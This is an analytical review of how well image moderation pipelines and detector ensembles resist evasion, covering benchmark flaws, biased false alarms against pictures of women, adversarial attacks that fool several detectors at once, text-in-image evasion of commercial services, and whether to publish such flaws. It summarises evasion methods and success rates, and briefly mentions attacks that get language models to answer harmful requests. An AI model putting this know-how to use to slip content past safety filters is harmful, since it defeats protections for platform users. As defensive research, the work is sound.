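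The comparison with other models is even less reliable. ShieldGemma 2 reportedly caught 93.56% of the unsafe images overall but only 40% of the 155 that contain both text and visual content. These figures cannot come from the same set of decisions, because even if the model had caught every unsafe image outside that group, its overall recall would be only 86%. The overall results also imply that it flagged about 93% of the safe images, which suggests a problem with the setup, so they may not measure the model fairly.

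These results all come from the company that develops and sells KidsNanny. It chose the benchmark and ran the test, and its staff selected the text images without seeing the models' outputs. The system is proprietary, the company withholds its exact components and training data, and nobody outside the company has verified the results. Panchal and colleagues acknowledge this and call it a direct conflict of interest.

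Even so, Panchal and colleagues could have reported exactly how many errors the visual stage and LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, had in common, because they ran both on every image. The visual stage missed 75 of the unsafe images and LlavaGuard missed 116. A pipeline that flagged an image whenever either model did would miss about 13 unsafe images if the models' errors were independent, and 75 if LlavaGuard missed everything that the visual stage missed. It would also flag between 133 and 224 of the 371 safe images.

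### Whose permitted pictures get flagged

False alarms limit how many detectors an operator can add under an any-flag rule. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers that researchers had used to filter datasets or the output of image generators. They used about 22,700 photographs of people that they assumed were safe, and 11,685 pictures without people as a control.

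The largest disparity came from a classifier built on CLIP, the feature extractor that most of the conventional UnsafeBench classifiers use. It flagged one control picture (0.009%), but 7.5% of the photographs of people from Google Conceptual Captions, a collection gathered automatically from the web. It flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of the pictures of men, based on how annotators perceived the people shown. Many of the women were playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of the wrongly flagged pictures most influenced the score, and the maps usually centred on faces, especially women's.

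The other two classifiers showed the same pattern on that collection, with rates of 1.2% against 0.2% and 5.5% against 4.1%. On a second set of photographs the gaps were smaller, and almost zero for one classifier. All three also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people, and Leu and colleagues advise caution. The CLIP-based classifier also flagged 12.3% of pictures of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64.

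Leu and colleagues tested the three classifiers separately, but their figures set bounds on how often a combination would wrongly flag pictures. If a flag from any one classifier were enough, the combination would wrongly flag between 18.5% and 25.3% of the pictures of women in the web collection, and between 4.1% and 5.0% of the pictures of men. If two of the three had to agree, the rates could be no higher than 6.8% and 0.9%, respectively. Requiring agreement would also miss more explicit images, but Leu and colleagues did not measure misses, because they lacked reliable labelled sets and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping explicit images. The audit covered older classifiers, and current ones may behave differently.

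### Labels, thresholds and the choice of pictures

Some of the errors in these tests are disagreements about where to draw the line. *MONET* (2026) describes a large image collection filtered with three explicit-content detectors, and reports that pictures sorted by score ranged from clearly safe to explicit with no obvious break. A benchmark still has to give each picture a yes-or-no label. Leu and colleagues note that the answer depends on culture and context, and on whether the picture is art. According to *Shieldstral*, many public safety datasets also contain labels that are simply wrong. Its own training data left out examples whose labels a language model disputed. This filtering probably removed many errors, but it may also have removed difficult images that people had labelled correctly.

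Testers then choose different thresholds. *SafeVision* (2025) counts an image as unsafe when NudeNet's nudity score is above 0.5. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses another version of NudeNet with a threshold of 0.8, because lower thresholds raised too many false alarms. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) lists a separate threshold for each benchmark, which a platform cannot do when it doesn't know in advance what kind of image will arrive next. According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), the Freepik classifier, one of the classifiers Panchal and colleagues compared with KidsNanny, sorts images into four grades from neutral to high, so a tester also has to decide which grades count as a flag.

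Such choices can matter more than the reported differences between models. On the same category of UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.624 for NudeNet, while Panchal and colleagues report 0.760. For ShieldGemma 2, its developers report 0.642 and Panchal and colleagues report 0.767, suggesting thresholds, instructions or image selection as possible reasons for the difference.

Benchmark images also differ from the images on a platform. Nearly two-thirds of the images in the sexual category are unsafe, and the safe ones came from searches for sexual content. KidsNanny wrongly flags 33% of those safe images, compared with around 1% of 11,685 pictures without people. If 1,000 of a million uploads were violating, it would flag about 331,000 permitted images at the higher rate and about 10,000 at the lower. Neither rate is a good estimate for a real service, where many permitted pictures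 show people but few resemble pornography. The audit by Leu and colleagues showed that a classifier can look almost perfect on pictures without people and still flag nearly a fifth of ordinary pictures of women.

A benchmark with few harmless lookalikes has the opposite fault, because a model can score well by blocking too much. *SingGuard* (2026) raises this objection. About 68% of the examples in the image and image-with-text parts of its own benchmark are permitted but sensitive material, such as medical or educational content. The objection also applies to some of the outside datasets on which Qu and colleagues tested GPT-4V. GPT-4V scored at least 0.92 on three sets that they describe as containing only unsafe images, so flagging everything would have scored a perfect 1. It scored 0.53 and 0.58 on the other two sets.

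Training on a benchmark's own images can also inflate a model's score. Qu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on most of UnsafeBench and tested it on the rest, where its F1 was 0.859, the best of the four models they compared. On the five outside datasets, its average F1 was 0.752, the worst of the four. Performance can vary widely even within one kind of content. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that different classifiers missed from 4.1% to 36% of its synthetic nude and sexual images when the context varied.

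None of these tests changes its images in response to the detector. An attacker can concentrate on the kinds of image a detector handles worst, so its average performance on a fixed collection may be a poor guide to its performance on the images an attacker would send. Two pipelines that both miss 10% of the harmful images in a benchmark could differ widely in how much effort an attacker needs to get one of the other 90% through. Panchal and colleagues have not tested KidsNanny on deliberately altered images, but list this as future work. Most benchmarks also test models that researchers can run themselves, so commercial services need separate audits.

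## Laboratory experiments on groups of detectors

To measure how well a group of detectors resists evasion, researchers alter images on purpose and count how many get through, since tests on unaltered images only show how the group treats people who aren't trying to evade it. An attacker who checks each attempt against the whole group is much stronger than one who alters an image to fool a single detector and hopes the rest will fail too. The image experiments so far have mostly used detectors of tampering, detectors of AI-generated pictures and digit classifiers, not OCR or nudity classifiers, so they apply most directly to a pipeline's authenticity check.

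### Combined defences against an informed attacker

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) used adaptive white-box attackers to test whether several weak defenses could add up to a strong one, which seemed plausible at the time. The study used up to 100 images from each of two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of tiny color photographs, and measured the overall size of each alteration with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

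One of the defences runs a classifier on an image and on two simplified copies, one with fewer colours and one smoothed. An ordinary image should get similar results each time, so a large disagreement suggests tampering. Its developers had reported 99.74% accuracy against attackers who were unaware of the defence. An attack by He and colleagues altered every test image so that the classifier mislabelled it and the check did not flag it. The altered photographs produced slightly less disagreement, on average, than the originals.

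On the digits, the alterations that beat the full check were 23% larger than those that beat color reduction alone. On the photographs they were smaller, averaging 0.60 compared with 0.95. This is odd because an image that passes the full check should nearly always pass color reduction too. The search against color reduction evidently missed smaller successful alterations. Sizes found this way are upper limits on what an attacker needs, so small differences between them mean little.

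Another defence combined a classifier for all ten digits with specialist classifiers that each handled only some of them. The attacker had to make the general classifier and every relevant specialist output the same wrong digit. He et al. did this for every test image, with alterations 81% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

The setup closest to a moderation pipeline combined three independently developed tampering detectors and flagged an image if any one of them did. Detector A examined the image itself, B examined features from the middle of the classifier, and C measured how unusual the classifier's final features were. He et al. first altered photographs to fool one detector at a time and recorded how often the same images fooled the others.

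| Images altered to fool | Also fooled A | Also fooled B | Also fooled C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Detector B | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Detector C | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Detector C adds almost nothing against images made to evade A or B, but the three detectors together still give some protection against an attacker who concentrates on one of them. Of the images made to evade A, 39% to 43% would have passed all three detectors. The share is 43% to 51% for images made to evade B, and at most 18% for those made to evade C.

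Most of that protection disappeared when the attacker worked against all three detectors at once. The average alteration needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 without any detectors to 0.18 with all three, which He and colleagues describe as still imperceptible. They suggest transfer as the explanation, but it can account for only part of the weakness, because the three detectors together would have stopped at least half of the images made to fool a single one. An informed attacker can succeed without transfer by finding an alteration that all the detectors accept, and such alterations existed close to the original images.

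Few people outside a platform have white-box access to its detectors, and results on tiny images may not hold for full-sized photographs. But the experiment shows why testing each detector separately, even with deliberately altered images, is not enough for an operator to infer how well the group resists attack. Attacking one detector at a time would have made this group look much stronger than it was.

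### Four detectors with separate evidence

The same changes could often mislead different models in these groups. D4, the detector of AI-generated images whose mathematical bounds appeared earlier, is designed to prevent this by giving each of its four models different frequency components of the image. All four are also hardened, meaning their training included altered images.

Hooda and colleagues tested D4 on generated pictures of bedrooms. They ran six black-box attacks on each detector, using 100 images and limiting queries to a number they estimated would cost roughly $50 to $75 on commercial services. The table also gives average precision on unaltered images. This measure summarises precision over all possible thresholds and reaches 100% if every generated image scores above every real one.

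| Detector | Average precision | Attack success, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Three different pixel-based models | 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Another set of three different pixel-based models | 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Three different pixel-based models, hardened | 100% | 18% to 97% |
| One hardened model with all frequencies | 98% | 6% to 93% |
| D4: four hardened models with separate frequencies | 93% | 0% to 28% |

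Every comparison detector failed on more than 90% of images under at least one attack, while D4 failed on 28% under its worst attack. Because the test used 100 images, the true rate for that attack could plausibly be between 20% and 38%. An attacker who tried all six attacks against D4 would succeed on at least 28% of these images, and on as many as 49% if each attack worked on different images.

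Different architectures were clearly not enough by themselves, because the three pixel-based groups used them and each failed badly under at least one attack. The most informative comparison is with the single hardened model, which also worked on frequencies and had the same kind of training. But the main experiment did not include four hardened models that each received all the frequencies. Some of D4's advantage could therefore come from having four models, and the results do not show how much comes from separating their inputs.

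D4 also did well on bedrooms produced by two other image generators, with the highest attack success rates against it being 15% and 0%. Hooda and colleagues then tested the detectors trained on bedrooms on generated faces, using the attack that had done best against D4. For one generator, D4's average precision on unaltered faces was 78%, compared with 98% for the single model, but the attack succeeded only 15% of the time against D4, compared with 97% against the single model. They write that D4's better resistance to attack probably outweighs its lower precision.

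Whether a group of detectors misses fewer violating images than a single detector depends on how many uploaders attack. Suppose the single detector misses 5% of unaltered violating images and the group misses 10%. (These rates are invented, because average precision cannot be converted into a miss rate.) Suppose also that, as in the main test, attackers get 93% of the images it would otherwise catch past the single detector, and 28% past the group. The group then misses fewer images overall only if attackers send more than about 8% of the violating uploads. The single detector would be better for content that few people disguise.

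Ordinary processing also reduced D4's average precision on the main set, from 93% to 83% after compression and to 78% after random noise was added. It was 92% after an alteration designed to remove the traces that frequency-based detectors rely on, although that alteration was not tailored to how D4 divides the frequencies.

Hooda and colleagues left white-box attackers to future work, so their results do not contradict the 2017 experiment, in which the attackers could inspect everything. D4 makes the search harder for an attacker who has to learn from a detector's outputs, but this experiment does not show how well it would withstand an attacker with access to all four models.

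### Why better coverage can come with more successful attacks

D4 was trained on images from diffusion models, the technique behind most current image generators, and did poorly on images from older generators called GANs. Hooda and colleagues therefore combined it with an existing pixel-based detector trained on GAN images, and flagged an image if any detector did. The pixel-based detector was excellent on unaltered GAN images, but every attack on it succeeded.

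| GAN images | D4 alone | Pixel-based detector alone | Both, any-flag rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 59% to 67% | 95% to 100% | 80% to 100% |
| Attack success | 11% to 28% | 100% | 54% to 67% |

The combination found many more GAN images than D4, but attacks on it succeeded much more often than attacks on D4. These results seem contradictory, because adding a detector under an any-flag rule cannot make it easier for any image to get through if the thresholds stay the same.

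These two rates probably describe different sets of images, because attack success rates normally count only images that were stopped at first. Suppose D4 stops 50 out of 100 GAN images, and an attacker gets 10 of those through, for a success rate of 20%. Adding the pixel-based detector raises the number stopped at first to 100. If an attacker can always fool the added detector, only the 40 images that D4 still catches are blocked, and the success rate is 60%. Ordinary uploaders now get no GAN images through instead of 50, but determined attackers still get 60 through (the 50 that D4 never flagged and the 10 altered to get past it).

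In that example, the added detector is worth having even though the published attack success rate triples. Operators would wrongly reject it if they looked only at that rate, and would overestimate its protection if they looked only at coverage. They can avoid both mistakes by counting all violating images that get through, with and without an attack.

The same thing can happen when an operator adds OCR to an explicit-content classifier. If the text detector is fragile, the text-only violations it adds will raise the pipeline's attack success rate, even though the new detector has done no harm. On the diffusion images, which D4 already handled better, the extra detector changed neither average precision nor attack success.

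### Screening with RAID

Running attacks takes expertise and computing time, so many developers of image detectors never do it. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) offers a ready-made test for detectors of AI-generated images. Its October 2026 revision contains 216,000 altered images made from 24,000 originals, of which 4,800 are real and the rest come from four image generators. Each original has nine altered versions, made with three methods at three strengths. Every alteration was designed to mislead seven detectors at once, in the hope that it would also mislead other detectors.

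Eddoubi and colleagues measure the effect of the attacks with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The researchers also alter the real images to make them look generated, so the attacks can push a detector's AUROC far below 0.5.

Before assembling the dataset, they attacked the source detectors one at a time. Three of the seven are built on the feature extractor CLIP. At the middle attack strength, images made to fool one CLIP-based detector reduced the AUROC of the other two to between 0.03 and 0.20. The same images barely affected two detectors built on convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Their AUROC stayed at 0.93 or higher.

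The three CLIP-based detectors in *RAID* failed together, even though they have different components on top of CLIP and were not all trained on the same images. This is the paper's most relevant finding for a pipeline with several picture classifiers. Most of the conventional classifiers in UnsafeBench also use CLIP, so two of them may not provide independent checks. However, Eddoubi and colleagues did not test explicit-content classifiers and excluded explicit pictures from the data.

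In another test, Eddoubi and colleagues attacked six of the source detectors together and then tried the altered images on the seventh. Differences between types of model no longer gave protection. AUROC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36, depending on which detector they left out, and for the two convolutional detectors it fell from 0.99 to 0.13 and 0.26. An attacker who prepares with a varied collection of models therefore does not need to know which kind a platform uses.

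Eddoubi and colleagues also tested the images on nine detectors that had not been used to make them. Four were simple classifiers that they had trained on top of existing image models. The AUROC of these four fell from between 0.82 and 0.89 to between 0.65 and 0.75 at the middle strength of alteration. Other groups had independently trained the remaining five, whose AUROC varied much more, from 0.70 to 0.93 before alteration and from 0.15 to 0.67 after it. Random noise with the same limit on pixel changes harmed detection much less than the deliberate alterations did, so poorer image quality alone does not explain the falls.

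*RAID* uses the term "attack success rate" for the percentage fall in AUROC, so its rates cannot be compared with D4's 28%, which is a share of images. An operator also cannot use them to work out how many generated pictures would pass at a particular threshold, partly because they also reflect alterations to real pictures, which someone trying to get a generated picture past a platform has no reason to make. Eddoubi and colleagues call the two higher alteration strengths bounded worst cases and do not claim that people would fail to notice them.

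A poor result on RAID is strong evidence that a detector is weak, because nobody tailored the images to it. A good result proves much less, and Eddoubi and colleagues call the test "necessary, not sufficient". In their experiments, the two convolutional detectors had an AUROC of at least 0.93 on images tailored to the CLIP-based detectors, but attacks aimed directly at either one reduced its AUROC to 0.00.

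The dataset will also become less informative as newer image generators produce pictures unlike those in it, and Eddoubi and colleagues say it needs regular updates. A developer who trained a detector on the released images could probably raise its score without making it any harder to fool in other ways.

The published results are for individual detectors, but an operator could learn more by running a whole group on the same files. For each altered image, the operator would record which detectors still flag it at their normal thresholds. The share of images that none of them flags is a direct measure of joint evasion for these alterations. An attacker who targeted that particular group could probably achieve a higher share.

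### How many alterations it takes to defeat a group

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for attacks on a group of models. It is the smallest number of altered versions of an image that together defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. This covers the cases between transfer rates, which describe how one altered image affects several models, and individual attack success rates, which describe an attacker who makes a new image for every model.

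Suppose the target is to defeat all ten detectors in a group. Systemic adversarial robustness is 0.1 if a single altered image fools all ten, 0.5 if it takes five images that each fool some of the detectors, and 1 if every detector needs its own image. It is also defined as 1 when no set of images reaches the target.

The measure suits a population of models, such as detectors at ten different platforms, better than a single pipeline. Under an any-flag rule, one image has to pass all ten detectors, so only a value of 0.1 means that joint evasion is possible. Values of 0.2 and 0.9 are equally good for that pipeline, although they would mean very different things for ten separate platforms. Under a majority rule, an operator can choose a lower target. If five flags out of ten stop an image, an attacker has to fool six detectors, and a value of 0.1 at a 60% target means that one altered image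 can do so.

Finding the exact value is impractical for large groups, because it would require searching every permitted alteration. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate it with repeated searches, each aimed at the models that are still undefeated. The estimate can be too high but not too low. If k* is the true number of images needed, k̂ is the estimate, and τ is the number of models to defeat, they prove that

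k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*.

Here α is the fraction of the maximum possible number of newly defeated models that every search is guaranteed to reach. A value of 1 would mean a perfect search.

Even a fairly good search can mislead the operator of an any-flag pipeline. Suppose one alteration fools all ten detectors, but each search finds an image that fools only half as many as the best image would. The successive images might defeat five detectors, then three more, then one, then one. The estimate would be 0.4 instead of the true 0.1, and the operator would wrongly conclude that no single image gets through. Because nobody can observe α for a real attack, a high estimate is weak evidence of safety. An estimate of 0.1 does show that the group can be defeated, because the search has found an image that defeats it.

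The experiments on images used three groups of 20 small classifiers of handwritten digits. Models in the least varied group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the middle group also differed in their training data and other aspects of training, and those in the most varied group had different architectures as well. When alterations to the images were tightly limited, the most varied group had substantially higher systemic robustness than the other two, and it remained more robust as the limit increased.

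This supports combining different kinds of model rather than retraining one kind several times. However, the most varied group was also the most accurate (99.2% on average, compared with 98.0% and 98.3%) and included more advanced networks, so some of its advantage may have come from members that were harder to fool individually.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also studied distillation, in which one model learns from another model's answers. They had a "teacher" network label 240,000 images of digits and continued training the 20 varied classifiers on its labels. Attacks on individual classifiers succeeded about as often as before, but defeating 85% of the group took far fewer distinct images. Because the test compared the classifiers only with their earlier versions, it cannot separate the effect of the shared teacher from that of the 240,000 shared training images.

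They found a similar pattern in language models, where an attack defeated a model by getting it to answer a harmful written request. In a group of eight, the average number of attacks needed to defeat every model fell from 5.4 to 4.1 after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after further training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. In a group of six, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. For ten smaller models with an 85% target, systemic robustness fell by 15.0% and individual robustness by 5.3%.

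None of these models moderates images, but the same risk could arise for platforms that train several moderation classifiers on labels from one large vision-language model. The classifiers might look different and do well in separate tests, yet share more weaknesses than they did before the training. The digit experiment suggests that their individual attack success rates would not reveal this change, so an operator would have to test the classifiers together before and after the training.

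### Face-spoof detection

Systems that verify identity by face recognition have a related problem, since someone may hold up a photograph of another person or wear a mask. Detecting such tricks is called presentation attack detection. An impersonator always has to get past both the detection software, which checks that the face is genuine, and the face recognition system, which checks that it belongs to the right person. OCR and a nudity classifier, by contrast, overlap only on some images.

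*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes NIST's evaluation of passive, software-only detectors that work on conventional two-dimensional images. According to the association AFCEA, 45 developers submitted 82 algorithms, and the evaluation included nine types of attack, from a photograph held up to the camera to a sophisticated mask. It covered both impersonation and evasion, which in this field means trying not to look like oneself. In NIST's announcement, Ngan said the aim was to evaluate developers' claims that their software could detect such attacks.

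Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation* reports that combining several algorithms improved performance in the evaluation, and calls this perhaps the most encouraging result for businesses. The improvement is evidence that independently developed detectors of the same thing can complement one another.

The combination might still fail against someone who designs spoofs to defeat it. The three tampering detectors of 2017 also complemented one another on images made to fool a single detector, but failed once the attacker took all of them into account. A fair test of a combined spoof detector would let the attacker revise a mask or photograph after seeing the combined detector's decisions. With 3,321 possible pairs among 82 algorithms, some of the best pair's lead on one set of spoofs will be due to luck, so a buyer should test that pair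 again on different spoofs.

Morphed photographs are a harder case because one picture blends two people's faces and may match both, so two people could use the same identity document. Guidance from NIST (2025) describes agencies using morph detectors together with face recognition and staff trained to compare faces and documents. It also covers what an agency might do after the software flags a photograph or an employee finds one suspicious. Border officers can compare the photograph with the person in front of them, but a platform that receives an altered image usually has only the file.

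## Audits of commercial moderation services

Researchers could run the detectors in those experiments themselves, and often inspect them. Vendors of commercial moderation services keep their models private, so an auditor can only upload an image and see the labels or scores that come back. A platform that rents the service usually sees no more than that, so an outside audit may be its only independent evidence about the detector.

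### Testing a model from outside

An auditor can submit images that people have already labelled to a service and calculate its miss and false-alarm rates. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used the same method on text to audit five commercial services, with four collections of hateful and harmless writing and more than five million queries. This method depends on correct labels, and it can make a service look biased against a group when the test examples about that group are harder to classify.

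Comparing matched pairs avoids both problems. Hartmann and colleagues took sentences that mentioned a group of people, changed only the word for the group, and compared the scores. A neutral sentence should score about the same whichever group it mentions, but replacing the majority term with a term for gay people raised the hate score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct score, only that both sentences should get the same one.

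An audit can compare a service's decisions on an original image and an altered copy with the same meaning. If the service flags the original but passes the copy, at least one decision is wrong. This comparison can't expose a service that passes both images in every harmful pair, so a good audit also needs labelled examples.

Audits of this kind are slow and can be expensive. In *Watching the Watchers* (2024), an earlier audit of four text services, some services accepted only one query per second, and one analysis took two weeks of continuous requests for two of the services. The paper therefore includes advice on choosing the most informative samples when resources are limited.

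### Three systems and 1,500 AI-generated images

In October 2026, *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos) tested two commercial services, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition, and one open model, ShieldGemma. The labelled sample contained 1,500 pictures from five image generators, a sixth of them made from ordinary news captions as a control.

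Eight people labelled the sample, with at least four votes on each picture. They rated sexual content, violence, self-harm, hate speech and stereotypes separately as absent, mild, moderate or extreme. The researchers counted any rating of mild or above as harmful. The systems flagged a picture when its score passed 0.5.

The table gives each system's recall, with its precision in brackets. Each row is sorted from lowest recall to highest, so the values in a column may come from different systems. The counts of harmful pictures are calculated from the published percentages.

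| Category | Harmful pictures | Lowest recall | Middle | Highest recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | about 184 | 20.1% (10.0%) | 30.4% (98.2%) | 70.7% (64.7%) |
| Violence | about 516 | 37.2% (59.3%) | 63.4% (93.7%) | 68.6% (93.4%) |
| Self-harm | about 94 | 14.9% (93.3%) | 58.5% (9.4%) | 64.9% (17.5%) |
| Hate speech | about 234 | 4.3% (3.5%) | 6.8% (100%) | 56.0% (22.4%) |
| Stereotypes | about 183 | 0% (0%) | 8.2% (5.2%) | 31.7% (9.9%) |

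The service with the middle result for sexually explicit pictures had a precision of 98.2% but a recall of only 30.4%. It flagged about 57 pictures, of which about 56 were explicit, but there were about 184 explicit pictures in total. A platform that used this service alone, at the same threshold, would publish about seven in ten explicit pictures like these. Its moderators might not notice, because they would see only the flagged pictures, nearly all of which would be explicit.

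The high precision would probably not hold on a real platform either. About 12% of the sample was explicit, and the service wrongly flagged roughly one of the other 1,316 pictures. If 1,000 of a million uploads were explicit, the same rates would mean 304 correct flags and about 760 wrong ones, a precision of 29%. The false-alarm rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single error, so the number of wrong flags could plausibly be from about 20 to 4,200.

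Some of the missed pictures were only mildly sexual, and a platform might allow them. But even if the service missed all of the roughly 56 mild pictures, it caught fewer than half of the moderate and extreme ones.

Much of the problem was the threshold. The same service had an AUROC of 0.92, so it usually scored explicit pictures above the others. A lower threshold would have caught many more explicit pictures but also raised more false alarms. The same was true of the system that found only 14.9% of the self-harm pictures but had an AUROC of 0.95.

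For stereotypes, all three systems had an AUROC just below 0.5, about the same as guessing, so no threshold would have produced good results. Two of the three have no category for hate speech or stereotypes in pictures, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used the highest score in any category. This makes low precision almost inevitable, because a correct flag for violence counts as a false alarm when the picture is not also hateful. For one of the two systems, the published rates also imply fewer flags under this rule (about 288) than for violence alone (about 379), which should be impossible. The last two rows of the table are better evidence of missing coverage than of how well the systems judge such material. The labels for hate speech and stereotypes are also less certain. Agreement between annotators was just over 0.6, compared with about 0.85 for sexual content and violence, and all eight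 annotators had a Greek cultural background.

An operator could run two of these systems and flag a picture if either one flags it. The two with the highest recall missed about 54 and 128 explicit pictures. Together they would miss about 38 if their errors were independent, and about 54 if the second system missed every picture that the first missed. Giakoumoglou and colleagues show examples of harmful pictures that none of the three systems flagged, so joint misses occur, but they report results by category only for each system separately.

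They also tested four open detectors of AI-generated images, whose average scores were 8 to 11 points lower on extreme pictures than on safe ones. After further training on social media images, some of them explicit, three of the detectors instead scored 13 to 16 points higher on the extreme pictures. The retrained detectors may partly have learned to treat explicitness as a sign of AI generation. Every picture in the labelled sample was AI-generated, so only a test on real explicit photographs could rule this out.

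Giakoumoglou and colleagues think the low recall was likely due in part to the pictures being artificial, since the vendors probably trained their systems mostly on real photographs. The researchers did not test the systems on a matching set of real harmful photographs, so the size of that effect is unknown.

### Harmful words inside pictures

When only the words in a picture break the rules, the decision depends on OCR and the text classifier. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OASIS, an early framework for testing how services handle such images. OASIS takes a harmful sentence that the service flags as text and turns it into a picture, with one alteration that leaves the words readable to people. The service should still flag it. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, and it is useful when they can't specify the right output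 for every input but know how two outputs should be related.

Three annotators examined 5,000 images from four social networks, two Western and two Chinese, to find realistic alterations. They identified 240 as both harmful and deliberately altered to avoid moderation. Wang and colleagues grouped these alterations into 21 rules and applied the rules to abuse, spam and pornographic text in English and Chinese. They then tested services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, in the versions available on 1 March 2023.

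Depending on the rule used to alter the pictures, a service's error rate ranged from 0% to the headline figure of 100%, at which every altered picture got past it. For abusive text, the unweighted average of the published rates over all five services and all 21 rules is about 53%. Weighting each rule by how often it appeared among the 240 real images lowers the average to about 41%, because the services made fewer errors on the most common alterations. The services did far better on 150 unaltered harmful images from the internet, detecting 97.8% on average.

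Wang and colleagues could not retrain the commercial services, but they could retrain their own research pipeline, which they built from open OCR software and a text classifier. They retrained both components on 1,000 altered pictures that had fooled the pipeline. Error rates, which varied by rule, fell from between 44% and 100% to between 4% and 36%, while accuracy on the original test sentences stayed about the same. They expect that retraining would help the commercial services too.

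The second test used the same alteration rules as the retraining, so it does not show how the pipeline would handle alterations absent from its training data. All the added examples were also labeled "toxic", so the classifier could have learned to treat any garbled text as harmful. Ordinary test sentences would not reveal this problem, but harmless images altered in the same ways might.

Later studies include images that contain text, but they do not isolate its effect as clearly. Some of the hateful images that got past all three systems in the October 2026 study contained text, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that distorted lettering may have hidden part of the meaning. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg and the University of Padua used about 600,000 queries to show that simple alterations could change the decisions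 of three commercial services. They concluded that none of the three should be a platform's only barrier.

### What an audit of one service leaves out

Audit results can go out of date without anyone outside the vendor knowing. Hartmann and colleagues found that the documentation for three of their five text services omitted the underlying model and version updates. They call their results a snapshot, although two of their three experiments gave consistent results when repeated about three months later. The OASIS figures are more than three years old, so they are weak evidence about the same companies' current products. A customer can at least check for changes by periodically resubmitting a fixed set of images.

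Services are hard to compare even when tested on the same day, because vendors define their categories differently and some do not define them clearly. Auditors have to decide which of a vendor's categories match their own labels. They also have to choose a threshold, and a platform that tuned the threshold on its own uploads might get much better results than the audit suggests.

A platform's overall miss rate can be lower than that of the moderation service it rents if it adds hash matching, a second classifier, user reports or human review, and higher if it ignores some of the service's flags. A platform can also apply different checks to content submitted by different routes, such as advertisements and ordinary posts. AI Forensics' *Pay-to-Play* (2025) identified more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements that Meta had approved over the previous year, while its systems removed identical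 material from ordinary users' posts. Because the material was identical, the classifier's ability to recognise it cannot fully explain the difference, and an audit that tested only ordinary posts would have missed the problem.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, vetted researchers can request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the duty to provide data does not cover separate companies that supply moderation to platforms, including Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary whose text service Perspective was one of the five services they tested. Auditors of such suppliers still depend on the access that any paying customer has.

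### Whether to publish

Publishing a weakness in a moderation service informs people who want to exploit it as well as people who rely on the service. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this but still argue for more openness, and their results for Perspective illustrate why. Jigsaw reported AUROC scores of 0.97 to 0.99 on its own test data. The audit reproduced those scores on a dataset that Jigsaw had published, but measured only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets. A customer who saw only Jigsaw's figures would have expected far better performance than they might get.

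Secrecy also protects less than it seems to when evaders already know the weakness. Wang and colleagues based their rules on what ordinary users were doing, so vendors and their customers probably learned the most from the publication. But a tested collection of methods with success rates saves a newcomer a lot of trial and error, even if every method was already in use somewhere. None of these audits measured whether evasion rose after publication, so the arguments for and against publishing both rely on judgment.

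An audit can often report its findings without releasing the test images or instructions for making more. A buyer needs to know the date, the categories, the threshold, who labelled the images and how many got through. Giakoumoglou and colleagues have not publicly released their dataset or generation pipeline, but may give vetted researchers access under an agreement that forbids malicious use and redistribution. This makes the results harder for others to check, but a public release would be worse because it would supply harmful images that moderation systems are known to miss.

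Auditors should normally give the vendor full details of a flaw before publishing a summary. In computer security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately and publish after an agreed delay, so that the company can repair it first. This practice fits moderation models imperfectly, because a vendor may need to retrain a model and check that the new one has not become worse at something else. But an open-ended delay would leave the service's customers unknowingly exposed, when they could be adding a second detector or sending more uploads to human review. A fixed deadline is therefore better than waiting for a complete repair. Auditors should also withhold some of their test images from the vendor, so that they can later check whether a repair works beyond the reported failures.

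## Evidence from platforms and from developers' own reports

Evidence of how many altered images people upload, and how many of those stay online, has to come from systems in use, because auditors choose which images to send to a service. Researchers have collected images from social media, platforms publish figures about their own moderation, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported how a new classifier performed on its users' uploads.

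### Altered pornography on two Chinese platforms

For their 2019 paper *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched 4,042,690 images from Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. They found more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements, about one in every thousand images, that spammers had altered to get past explicit-content classifiers. Each advertisement had to show enough to attract viewers and also tell them where to go next.

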